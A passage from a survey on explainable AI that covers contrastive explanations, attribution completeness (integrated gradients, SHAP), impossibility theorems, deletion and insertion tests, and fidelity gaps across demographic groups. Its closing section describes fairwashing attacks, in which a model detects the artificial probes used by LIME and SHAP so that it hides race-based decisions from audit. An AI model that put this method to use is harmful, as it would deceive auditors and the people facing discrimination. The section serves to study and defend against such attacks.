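Participants learned significantly more with a predicted foil than with an ordinary explanation (d = 0.35). The random foil did little better than the ordinary explanation, which suggests that much of the benefit came from addressing a likely mistake and not just from making a comparison. But the difference between predicted and random foils was not significant (d = 0.26, p = 0.09).

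The contrastive explanations did not improve decisions while the AI was giving advice. Participants were right 56% of the time with a predicted foil and 58% with an ordinary explanation, and both groups followed 58% of the AI's wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong, the predicted foil was wrong too, so the comparison did not help participants find the right answer.

Using the participant's own answer as the foil guarantees that the foil is relevant, but participants in this group felt less competent and less in control than those who saw a predicted foil before deciding. The experiment measured learning only immediately after the task.

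*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studied programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation contains six reasons, including that a colleague was out of her office. Explaining why the agent chose its own card instead of someone else's takes only two reasons, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated programs, full explanations grew beyond ten reasons while the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length.

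Winikoff then surveyed people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed 104 responses. Participants significantly preferred the contrastive explanation in two of six scenarios and the full explanation in two others. They did not rate either type significantly higher for quality or level of detail.

Participants trusted the robot and the drone more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot, and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. Contrastive explanations also made participants feel they understood the system better in one of the six scenarios, but this is weak evidence given the number of tests. The survey did not measure whether they actually understood it better.

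In two scenarios, participants who received a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who received none. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce confidence. Contrastive explanations did not reduce confidence, but they did not significantly increase it compared with no explanation either.

A poorly chosen foil may account for some of the mixed preferences. In a scenario where participants preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one explained why the robot had turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. It left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which anyone who had not thought of tossing it may have wanted to know.

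## How much of a single prediction does an explanation account for?

Many explanation methods are meant to account for a whole prediction, not only the difference between two outcomes. Researchers check this by adding up the attributions to see if the total matches the model's output, or by removing features from the input to see if the decision changes.

### Attributions that add up

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the real one. For a model F, an input x and a reference x′, the attribution of feature i is:

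IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed that these attributions satisfy additive completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in height.

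The completeness axiom prevents a fault of the plain gradient. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its only feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. If the feature is 2, the gradient is 0, so the feature gets no credit even though it caused the whole rise. The axiom requires the attributions to add up to 1, so the feature gets full credit. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the axiom as a check that the accounting is "somewhat comprehensive". They consider it desirable when people use the model's score as a number, for example to set an insurance premium.

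SHAP has a matching property, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call local accuracy. The average prediction, φ₀, plus all the attributions must equal the model's output. The attribution of feature i is its Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given way of representing missing features, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and two further conditions. The first is that a missing feature gets an attribution of zero. The second is that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution stays the same or grows in every combination of other features, its attribution does not fall.

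Two methods can satisfy the axiom and still divide the same total differently. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers. With a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

Some researchers also use the sum as a test of quality. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods that satisfy the axiom pass this test automatically, so passing is no evidence that the individual attributions are right.

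### Two models with the same attributions

Attributions can add up to the output without covering the model's behaviour. One model below multiplies its two features, and the other averages them.

| Input | x₁ × x₂ | 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

At input (1, 1) with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives both models the attributions (0.5, 0.5). Along the path, each feature's slope in the first model rises steadily from 0 to 1, so it averages 0.5. In the second model the slope is 0.5 throughout. Shapley values are also (0.5, 0.5) for both.

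Someone who sees these attributions would probably expect removing one feature to halve the output. That is true of the second model, but the first model's output would fall to 0. Shapley values for two features determine the difference between the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not their size. Both outputs could be 10 and the attributions would still be (0.5, 0.5). The problem grows with the number of features, since a model with 20 on/off features has over a million possible inputs, but an attribution summarises its behaviour in 20 numbers.

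*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu et al., 2023) measures this shortfall with the insertion error, which is the difference between the sum of a set of features' attributions and the change in output when only those features are inserted into an empty input. For the multiplying model, the attributions (0.5, 0.5) have an error of 0.5 for each single feature and 0 for the pair. The total is 1, which is the lowest possible for any two attributions.

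You et al. proved that for some functions in which features act together, an attribution's total error can't fall below a certain level. The minimum errors they computed grew roughly exponentially with the number of features. They were studying networks that compute each prediction as a sum of contributions, but the same arithmetic applies to any attribution.

Attributing the prediction to groups of features removes the error. The model that multiplies two features needs only one group, containing both, with an attribution of 1. You et al. proved that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups. The explanation is complete in a much stronger sense, but it may be too long to read if the polynomial has many terms.

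### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a user can infer from attributions that add up. They considered questions about how the output changes when one feature varies within a range around its current value. For example, an applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise their score.

The main theorem covers methods that satisfy two axioms, additive completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both.

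The theorem also requires the reference to lie at least partly outside the range the user is asking about. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

Under these conditions, a model can combine any attribution with any behaviour near the input. Suppose a score depends only on income, the applicant earns 50,000 and the reference income is 0. In one model, the score falls from 5 at the reference to 3 at 40,000, then rises to 5 at 50,000 and keeps rising. In another, it rises from 5 to 7 at 40,000, then falls to 5 at 50,000 and keeps falling. Income gets an attribution of 5 − 5 = 0 in both models, but a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score in the first and lower it in the second.

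Bilodeau and colleagues express the result in terms of two probabilities of answering correctly. Sensitivity is the worst-case probability that the user detects a behaviour when the model has it. Specificity is the worst-case probability that the user correctly rules it out when the model has the alternative behaviour. For any rule based only on the attribution:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "yes" scores 0 and 1. Attributions therefore can't guarantee anything better than guessing.

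The attributions are still correct, because the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score is zero. The mistake is to conclude that income doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues found this kind of inference in a study of clinical trials, where researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's overall hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

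The theorem concerns the worst case, so real networks might behave better. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether attributions showed which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. On some tabular datasets, gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

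The theorem leaves several options open. All the usual methods describe a linear model correctly, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. A user can also query the model directly. To detect whether changing a feature ever changes the output by at least ε, the user can try n random values of the feature. If L limits how steeply the output can change and δ is the size of the range, the probability of detection is at least:

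1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 queries give a probability of about 90%. The number of queries needed rises quickly when features can change together. In an example with ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues needed about 20,000 queries for a similar guarantee.

### Replies to the theorems

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) think the theorem results from very general assumptions. They also consider additive completeness too restrictive when combined with the requirement that unused features get zero. They show that if an attribution meeting both requirements is also linear and changes smoothly with the model, it must be close to the gradient times the distance from the reference when the model is nearly linear. The possible deviation grows with the model's curvature.

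Their alternative keeps linearity but drops additive completeness. In its simplest two-feature form, each feature's attribution is the model's output averaged over all values of the other feature. If both features range from 0 to 1, the attributions at input (1, 1) are (0.5, 0.5) for the multiplying model and (0.75, 0.75) for the averaging model. This distinguishes the two models, but the averaging model's attributions add up to 1.5 although its output is only 1. Other pairs of models could still share an attribution.

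Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reached a more general negative result in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves possible. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can use tiny branches to give any predictions on a finite sample and still produce the required SHAP values. This remains true when any finite number of inputs are explained.

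SHAP becomes informative for a decision tree if the user knows that the tree has at most K levels, because it then has at most 2ᴷ leaves and can't fit every pattern. Gradients become informative if the user knows that they are limited in size and can't change too abruptly. Günther and colleagues therefore recommend telling users how complex the model is along with giving them the explanation.

Günther and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which an explanation is informative only if it excludes possibilities with certainty. A user who has good reason to think that extremely irregular models are unlikely could still learn something from an explanation that fails this standard. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work and accept that explanations can be useful heuristics for debugging.

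*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) uses "complete" differently, to mean that an explanation ranks every feature. It proves that when features are strongly related, no ranking can be complete, faithful to the model and stable under retraining. It also says Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is wrong, since SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues is about what users can infer from such methods.

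### How the reference changes the answer

Additive completeness is always relative to a reference, and choosing a different reference can reverse the explanation. The table shows the attributions for the two models at input (1, 1). Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same attributions in every row.

| Reference | x₁ × x₂ | 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
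| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Average over all four on/off inputs | (0.375, 0.375) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The attributions in each row add up correctly for that row's reference. The reference works like a foil for the input. With (1, 0) as the reference, the question is why the model gave this output for (1, 1) rather than the one it gives for (1, 0), and only the second feature differs. The two models have the same attributions in the first row but not in the others, so using several references can also reveal differences between models that don't show up with just one.

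Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with an output near zero, such as a black image, so that the attributions add up to almost the whole output. A neutral value for a patient's blood pressure is harder to find, because zero is far from normal. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) considers counterfactuals as references for medical models. It proves that, if the model is smooth enough, a reference closer to the ideal counterfactual gives a smaller upper bound on the error of integrated gradients, though the actual error may not be smaller.

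In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, a reference with every feature at its minimum generally worked better than one with every feature at zero, which was each feature's average after rescaling. They saw no way to choose the right reference in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

### Keeping and removing the named features

Other tests of completeness use the features that an explanation identifies as important. In the preservation check, researchers keep only those features and see whether the decision stays the same. In the deletion check, they remove those features and see whether the decision changes. Nauta and colleagues classify both as tests of output-completeness.

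The preservation check tests sufficiency, or whether the named features are enough to produce the decision. The deletion check tests necessity, or whether removing that set of features changes the decision. An explanation can pass one check and fail the other.

Suppose one lender approves applicants only if they have a high income and a guarantor, while another requires either one. An applicant has both, and each lender approves. Removing a feature means treating it as absent.

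| Lender's rule | Features named | Preservation check | Deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | Income | Fail | Pass |
| Both required | Income and guarantor | Pass | Pass |
| Either is enough | Income | Pass | Fail |
| Either is enough | Income and guarantor | Pass | Pass |

An explanation that names both features always passes the checks here, so they can't show whether the lender needs both or only one. It would still pass if it also named an irrelevant postcode.

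If an explanation names the whole input, preserving the named features leaves the decision unchanged, and deleting them usually changes it, because the input is then blank. Nauta and colleagues note that highlighting an entire image is output-complete for this reason. Researchers therefore also have to report the size of an explanation, and ideally compare the explanation with random sets of features of the same size.

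Even a correct explanation fails the deletion check when the model gives a blank input the same decision as the real one. If a lender refuses an applicant and would also refuse a blank application, deleting every feature leaves the decision unchanged. An explanation that names no features would then pass the preservation check.

For attributions, researchers often remove features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and plot the model's score after each step to get an incremental deletion curve. The deletion check corresponds to the single point on this curve where all the important features have been removed. Researchers can also start with an empty input and insert features in the same order, which gives an insertion curve. They usually summarise each curve by the area under it, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

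Suppose a model has four features, and deleting them in ranked order takes the score from 1 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and finally 0. With the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is 0.3. If the score fell in a straight line, the area would be 0.5. A straight line doesn't always mean the explanation is bad, because a model that relied equally on all four features would produce one for every order. Nauta and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the curve with one for a random order.

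According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, DeYoung and colleagues use "comprehensiveness" for the drop in the prediction when the top features are removed, and "sufficiency" for the drop when only those features remain. These names, too, can be confusing, because a good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score but a low sufficiency score.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing part of an image usually means painting over it, and the network may never have seen such a picture in training. The score for the class could then fall because the picture is unfamiliar, even if the removed part contained no evidence for that class. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem in 2017 and turned to axioms because they couldn't find an empirical test that separated the effects of altering the data from faults in the model or the explanation. Axioms don't fully avoid the problem,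 because computing Shapley values, an axiomatic method, also requires combinations of the real input and the reference that may be unlike any training example.

Mask outlines that reveal the class are a problem here too, since a cat-shaped grey hole in a photograph still suggests a cat.

These problems bias the tests in opposite directions. Strange inputs tend to lower the model's score, which makes an explanation look better on the deletion check and worse on the preservation check. A revealing outline can keep the score high, making the explanation look worse on deletion and better on preservation. The two biases won't necessarily cancel out, because their sizes depend on the model and the picture.

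One remedy is to retrain the model. Nauta and colleagues describe work by Hooker and colleagues, who removed from the data the features that an explanation method ranked highest and trained a new model on what remained. The altered inputs then resemble the new model's training data, but Nauta and colleagues point out that the test no longer evaluates whether the explanation is correct for the original model.

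Retraining a model after removing features can make a correct explanation look wrong when features carry overlapping information. Suppose the original model relies only on income, and job title predicts income well. When researchers remove income, a new model can learn to use job title and may be almost as accurate, so income would seem not to have mattered. A new model could also stay accurate by learning to recognise classes from the outlines of the removed areas. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Comparing ten explanation methods at nine levels of removal would take 90 training runs, before any repeats.

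The other remedy is to fill the gap with something realistic. Chang and colleagues used a generative network to fill in deleted features, and Ismail and colleagues replaced them with values from the original data distribution. This keeps the original model, but the result also depends on the replacement method. If a cat's ear is deleted, a good generative network might use the rest of the body to generate a new one. The classifier's score would stay high, even though the ear may have been important evidence. Drawing replacement values from real data is simpler, but a value that is normal by itself may not fit the rest of the input, such as a salary of 200,000 for a 12-year-old.

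Even with realistic inputs, a model can produce the same output through a different computation. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that a high insertion score shows that the retained pixels are enough to produce the output, but not that the network used the same internal pathway as it did for the original image.

### Recent benchmarks

Recent studies don't produce a single ranking of explanation methods. One reason is that rankings on deletion and insertion tests are highly sensitive to what replaces the removed features, as *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds. A method that does best when researchers paint pixels black may therefore not do best when they blur them.

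A score that combines insertion and deletion still depends on how missing pixels are replaced. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. It replaces missing pixels with zeros for deletion and with a blurred copy of the image for insertion, so the two curves test the model on different kinds of unfamiliar input. The paper also measures how other replacements change the scores.

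Different methods can do best on the deletion and insertion tests, even on the same data. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) compares explanations of models that divide images into labelled regions. RIA, which intervenes on regions of the image, did best on deletion. GPA, a gradient-based method, did best on insertion on both datasets. The paper observes that broader maps tend to score better on insertion, which is a milder form of the whole-image problem.

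The paper's own method, DEA, combines gradients with interventions. It beat both gradient-based methods on deletion in every completed run, but was less faithful than RIA by the same measure. However, RIA was the least stable of the intervention methods, so the best method depends on whether the user cares more about stability or deletion scores. The paper advises against ranking methods by insertion alone.

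*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) includes contrastivity in its comparisons. In one comparison of two methods, the insertion test favoured one, the random logit test favoured the other, and the deletion test detected no difference. Choosing by insertion score would have selected the method whose explanations depended less on the class.

Comparing a method with random rankings avoids some of these problems, because researchers remove the same number of features in both cases. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested SHAP this way on 30 series of sales figures. The attributions beat random order by an average of 0.217 on deletion and 0.271 on insertion, and both differences were statistically significant. But the advantage varied much more between series on insertion than on deletion. The reported statistics imply a standard deviation of about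 0.45 for insertion, well above the average advantage, so the attributions may have been no better than random order for some of the 30 forecasts.

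## Does the explanation hold for all inputs and all groups of people?

An explanation that accounts well for the decision about one applicant may be wrong for the next. To test explanations on many inputs, researchers usually measure fidelity, the share of inputs on which a surrogate gives the same output as the model, or coverage, the share of inputs to which an explanation applies. Both are averages, so they can be high even when the explanation fails for a whole group of people.

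### Fidelity and coverage

If B is the model, E is the surrogate and N is the number of test inputs, then:

fidelity = (number of inputs x for which E(x) = B(x)) / N

Fidelity compares the surrogate with the model, not with the truth. A surrogate that repeats the model's mistakes therefore scores higher than one that corrects them. When the output is a number instead of a class, researchers measure the average error. *ExplainReduce* (2025) also calls this error "fidelity", so lower fidelity is better in that paper.

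A surrogate gives an answer for every input, but a rule applies only to inputs that meet its condition. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018) defines the coverage of a rule "if A, then B" as P(A), the share of inputs that meet the condition. Confidence is P(B | A), the share of those inputs that get outcome B.

Suppose half of the bank's 800 salaried applicants have a high income. The model then approves 400 salaried and 100 self-employed applicants.

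| Rule | Coverage | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| High income → approve | 50% | 90% |
| Salaried and high income → approve | 40% | 100% |
| Self-employed and long account history → approve | 10% | 100% |

The broadest rule is wrong for 50 self-employed applicants with a high income but a short account history. The narrowest rule is always right when it applies, but it applies to only 100 of the 1,000 applicants. In the extreme case, a rule that listed every detail of one applicant would have 100% confidence but cover only that person.

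A rule can have high confidence even when its condition is unrelated to the outcome. If the bank approved 95% of all applicants, a rule with a random condition would be right about 95% of the time. Pedreschi and colleagues therefore also list lift, which is the rule's confidence divided by the overall share of inputs that get the outcome. A lift of 1 means the condition makes no difference. The broadest rule in the table has a lift of 1.8, and the other two have a lift of 2.

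Fidelity also needs a baseline, because a surrogate that always predicted "approve" would match that lenient bank 95% of the time. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) compares a local surrogate's error with that of a simple reference predictor, and finds that the result depends on which inputs researchers use for the test. In one experiment, the surrogate did much worse near the input it was meant to explain than across the whole neighbourhood, because most of the sampled points lay farther away, where the surrogate matched the model better.

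Rules that explain single decisions are often wrong about other cases. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) tests rules for global consistency, which means that every input that satisfies a rule gets the same outcome. Rules from two existing methods, Anchor and MinSetCover, often failed this test. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) looks for false positives, which are cases that fit the explanation of a favourable decision but got an unfavourable one from the model. On three credit datasets, LIME's explanations had false positive rates of 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3%, while the paper's own rules had no false positives. A rule that fits only one applicant would also have none, so this result should be reported with the share of applicants each rule covers.

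### Soundness and completeness for three kinds of explanation

Singh, Cyras and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them*, extend these two ideas beyond rules to counterfactuals and feature importance. They call explaining sound if the model behaves as explained, and complete if explanations can be given for the model's outputs on any inputs. They formulate both properties for all three types of explanation, with at least one metric for each combination of property and type.

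Their soundness is close to what this field more often calls correctness, and their completeness is close to coverage. They treat both as parts of correctness, which adds to an already confusing vocabulary.

For rules, confidence measures soundness and coverage measures completeness. For counterfactuals, soundness could be the share of suggested changes that reverse the decision. Suppose the bank tells all 500 refused applicants that a higher income would have got them the loan. This is true of the 400 salaried applicants and false of the 100 self-employed ones, so the advice is 80% sound. It is only 50% complete, because the other 500 applicants, who were approved, get no counterfactual.

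A simple measure of soundness for feature importance would be the share of applicants for whom changing the top-ranked feature can change the decision. If the bank names income as the top feature for everyone, this share is also 80%. Completeness is easy to achieve here because most attribution methods return numbers for any input.

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) describes a general trade-off in which counterfactual methods favour soundness and attribution scores favour completeness. It uses "completeness" to mean that an explanation generalises to other examples, which is a stricter requirement than giving every example an explanation. By that standard, the explanation "income" generalises only to the other salaried applicants.

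### How many explanations does it take?

Explaining each input separately covers every input, but can produce too many explanations for a person to read. Pedreschi and colleagues propose starting with a rule for each case and then merging similar rules into a smaller set. They argue that a single set of global rules, trained directly on the model's decisions, is often too crude or too complex.

The minimum size of the final set depends on how varied the model's reasons are. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measured this for image classifiers. They explain a behaviour, which is a set of images that the model treats alike, such as all the deer images it classifies correctly or all the truck images it misclassifies.

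Their explanations consist of concepts, such as "harbour" or "forest". An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the prediction when the researchers erase all other concepts from the network's internal representation. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. Both sets must be minimal, which means that they contain no superfluous concepts.

Requiring minimality distinguishes a lender who requires both a high income and a guarantor from one who accepts either, which the preservation and deletion checks could not do. For an applicant with both, the strict lender's decision has one abductive explanation, containing both features, and two contrastive explanations, each containing one feature. The lenient lender's decision has two abductive explanations, each containing one feature, and one contrastive explanation, containing both.

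Canizales and colleagues used CLIP, a model that links images to text, to find directions in the network's internal representation that correspond to 150 to 300 concepts. For each behaviour, they searched for explanations of up to 700 images, taken from photographs of animals and objects and from satellite pictures. A single image could have hundreds or thousands of valid explanations.

To measure coverage, they picked the explanation that applied to the most images, then repeatedly added the one that covered the most new images. For each of the four behaviours they report in detail, at most five explanations covered every image with the best method for erasing concepts, and at most ten did with the next-best method. The remaining explanations formed a long tail, each applying to only a few images. Explanations with one or two concepts generally covered more images than longer ones.

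These figures cover only images for which keeping the whole vocabulary of concepts preserved the prediction, so "every image" excludes any that the concepts could not explain. A short list of explanations also covers every image more easily when each image has many valid ones. If an image has 500 explanations, finding one of them on a list of five does not mean that the others are unimportant.

An explanation can have high coverage and still not make sense. For pictures of ships that CLIP classified correctly, one of the five explanations with the highest individual coverage combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". The classifier may use features that resemble a sausage, or the method may have matched "sausage" to the wrong direction.

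### Who gets the wrong explanation?

Rare cases are a bigger problem when they belong to the same group of people. The rule "approve if income is high, otherwise refuse" matches the bank's model on 900 of 1,000 applicants. The table shows where the 100 disagreements occur.

| Applicants | Number | Model | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 800 | Decides by income | Always agrees |
| Self-employed, high income and long history | 50 | Approve | Approve |
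| Self-employed, high income and short history | 50 | Refuse | Approve |
| Self-employed, low income and long history | 50 | Approve | Refuse |
| Self-employed, low income and short history | 50 | Refuse | Refuse |

Fidelity is 100% for salaried applicants and 50% for the self-employed, which is no better than chance. This gap is not visible in the overall figure of 90% because four fifths of the applicants are salaried.

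In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for such gaps in real data. They measured how far fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average, and the mean difference in fidelity between pairs of groups. For the bank, the first gap is 40 percentage points and the second is 50.

They trained neural networks and logistic regression models on four datasets, then explained each model with two local methods, LIME and SHAP, and two global surrogates. The surrogates were a small decision tree and an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The table gives the neural network results in percentage points. Each cell shows the worst group's shortfall from the average, followed by the mean difference between groups.

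| Prediction and groups | Records | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000, by sex | 48,842 | 6.9 / 20.6 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 1.1 / 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race (5 groups) | 20,427 | 21.4 / 12.2 | 13.5 / 7.3 | 11.5 / 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 21,139 | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 2.0 |
| Reoffending, by race (2 groups) | 6,150 | 0.9 / 2.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 2.3 |

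The gaps were large on the income and bar exam data and small on the other two datasets. LIME's gaps on the income and bar exam data were much smaller when the model was a logistic regression, perhaps because LIME's surrogates are linear too.

The group with the worst explanations was sometimes the majority. With two groups, the worse-served group's shortfall from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the data. On the income data, LIME's shortfall of 6.9 points is about a third of the 20.6-point gap, so the other group must have made up about a third of the records and the worse-served group about two thirds.

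SHAP had no gaps between groups when it used every feature. Its attributions always add up to the model's output, which guarantees a perfect match for everyone, so this result isn't evidence of fairness. Gaps appeared when SHAP used fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations short. LIME's gaps also grew as it used fewer features.

Balagopalan and colleagues also proved a link between these gaps and audits for discrimination. An auditor might compare the rates at which a surrogate approves two groups and assume that the model's rates differ by the same amount. The auditor's error equals the difference between the two groups' mean residuals, where a residual is the surrogate's output minus the model's.

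Positive and negative residuals cancel out, so a surrogate can match the model's approval rates and still explain its decisions about one group badly. The bank's income rule approves 50 self-employed applicants whom the model refuses, and refuses another 50 whom the model approves. Both therefore approve half of the self-employed, and an audit of approval rates would miss the rule's errors.

### Attempts to close the gaps

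Balagopalan and colleagues tried giving more weight to the cases that surrogates get wrong. For LIME, they trained each local surrogate once, found the examples it misclassified, and trained it again with extra copies of those examples. When the models were neural networks, this reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets. It had no effect on the reoffending data, and gaps of 1 to 2 points remained on the income data.

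For the decision trees, they added copies of records from the smaller groups until all groups were equally large. This did not reliably narrow the gap, and it made the gap substantially larger for the logistic regression model of deaths in intensive care.

The bank example shows why rebalancing can fail. Suppose half of the salaried applicants have a long account history, regardless of their income. A surrogate that decides by account history alone would match the model for every self-employed applicant but only half of the salaried ones. If both groups count equally, this surrogate is exactly as good as one that decides by income. Rebalancing only changes which group gets the poor explanation, because no single-feature rule can describe the model's decisions for both. Letting the surrogate also use employment status would remove the gap.

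Changing the model is another option. When the researchers trained the bar exam model to pass different races at more similar rates, the decision tree's mean gap between groups fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But the new model predicted a pass for over 99% of students, so almost any surrogate could have imitated it.

Another experiment used only features that carried no information about the protected group. On the intensive care data, this reduced the gaps in accuracy to between 0 and 0.6 points, but the gaps in how well the surrogate ranked patients by risk were still as large as 6.6 points for decision trees. On the bar exam data, the remaining features were so uninformative that every model gave all students the same prediction.

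### Gender gaps in explanations of language models

Later work has found group differences in other measures of explanation quality. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six attribution methods on five small language models, the largest with about 355 million parameters. They compared explanations for male and female texts on seven metrics. Four of these remove or mask words to test whether the highlighted ones mattered, two measure how simple the explanation is, and one measures how much it changes when the input changes slightly.

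The researchers used one dataset for two tasks. It has 1,610 pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". Another dataset has 1,675 such pairs about stereotypes. The researchers also turned records of 6,172 criminal defendants into text.

The difference between the genders was statistically significant in 72.4% of the 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, metric and random seed, and was at least 0.2 standard deviations in 54.8%. Differences were also common in models that the researchers trained from scratch on only the paired sentences, where the two genders appear in identical contexts. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that biased training data cannot be the only cause and that the explanation methods contribute.

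However, the task for those paired sentences was to identify the gender, so comparing male with female sentences also meant comparing two classes. A model may rely on different evidence for each class even if the method treats both fairly. On the other datasets, where gender was not the answer, two of the metrics, which mask words partially instead of removing them, showed far fewer differences. They showed significant gaps in fewer than 40% of runs on the defendants and fewer than 20% on the stereotypes. The versions that remove words completely still showed gaps in 63% and 71.5% of runs.

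*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) tries to reduce the gaps between groups by training a language model to suppress demographic information and to match its explanations to reasons that people gave. This model had smaller gaps than two standard models, and its explanations agreed better with the human reasons. But agreement with people is a test of plausibility, and doesn't show that the explanations came to describe the model equally accurately for every group.

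### The same outputs for different reasons

Even perfect fidelity for every group would not show that a surrogate uses the same factors as the model. The income rule matches the model's decisions for 100 self-employed applicants only because their income and account history happen to lead to the same decision. The model does not use their income at all. The rule therefore agrees with the model for 900 applicants but gives the true reason for only 800.

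Anders and colleagues proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) that, for any classifier, someone can construct another that gives the same output on all the data but has arbitrarily manipulated explanations. The new classifier differs from the original only where no real inputs occur.

Suppose an application form records income twice, as x₁ and x₂, so the two are always equal. One model computes its score as x₁. Another computes x₁ + c(x₂ − x₁), where c can be any number. Both give every real applicant the same score, because x₂ − x₁ is always zero. But the gradient of the first model is (1, 0), and that of the second is (1 − c, c). If c is 1, the gradient attributes the score entirely to x₂, and if c is 100, the attributions are −99 and 100. A surrogate has the same fidelity to both models on real applicants.

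Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of an explanation that lies along directions in which real data vary. In this example, the two incomes can only rise or fall together, so the corrected gradient is (0.5, 0.5) whatever the value of c. This correction requires estimating those directions, which takes a lot of computation for large collections of images.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) devised an attack in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that also exploits unrealistic inputs. Many of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP feed to the model look nothing like real data. A dishonest bank could add a detector for such copies, so that its model decides real applications by race and artificial ones by income. The explanations would then mostly describe the income rule. *SHLIME* (2025), which proposes a defence, reproduces results in which such models fooled both methods on data about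 criminal defendants.

A fidelity test on the artificial copies would not expose this attack, because the model does decide by income on those copies. Comparing LIME's surrogate with the model on real applications could expose it, since the two would disagree whenever race and income led to different decisions. The same check would not work for SHAP, whose attributions add up to the real output even when they are assigned to the wrong features. It would also not work against the construction by Anders and colleagues, where the outputs on real data are identical.

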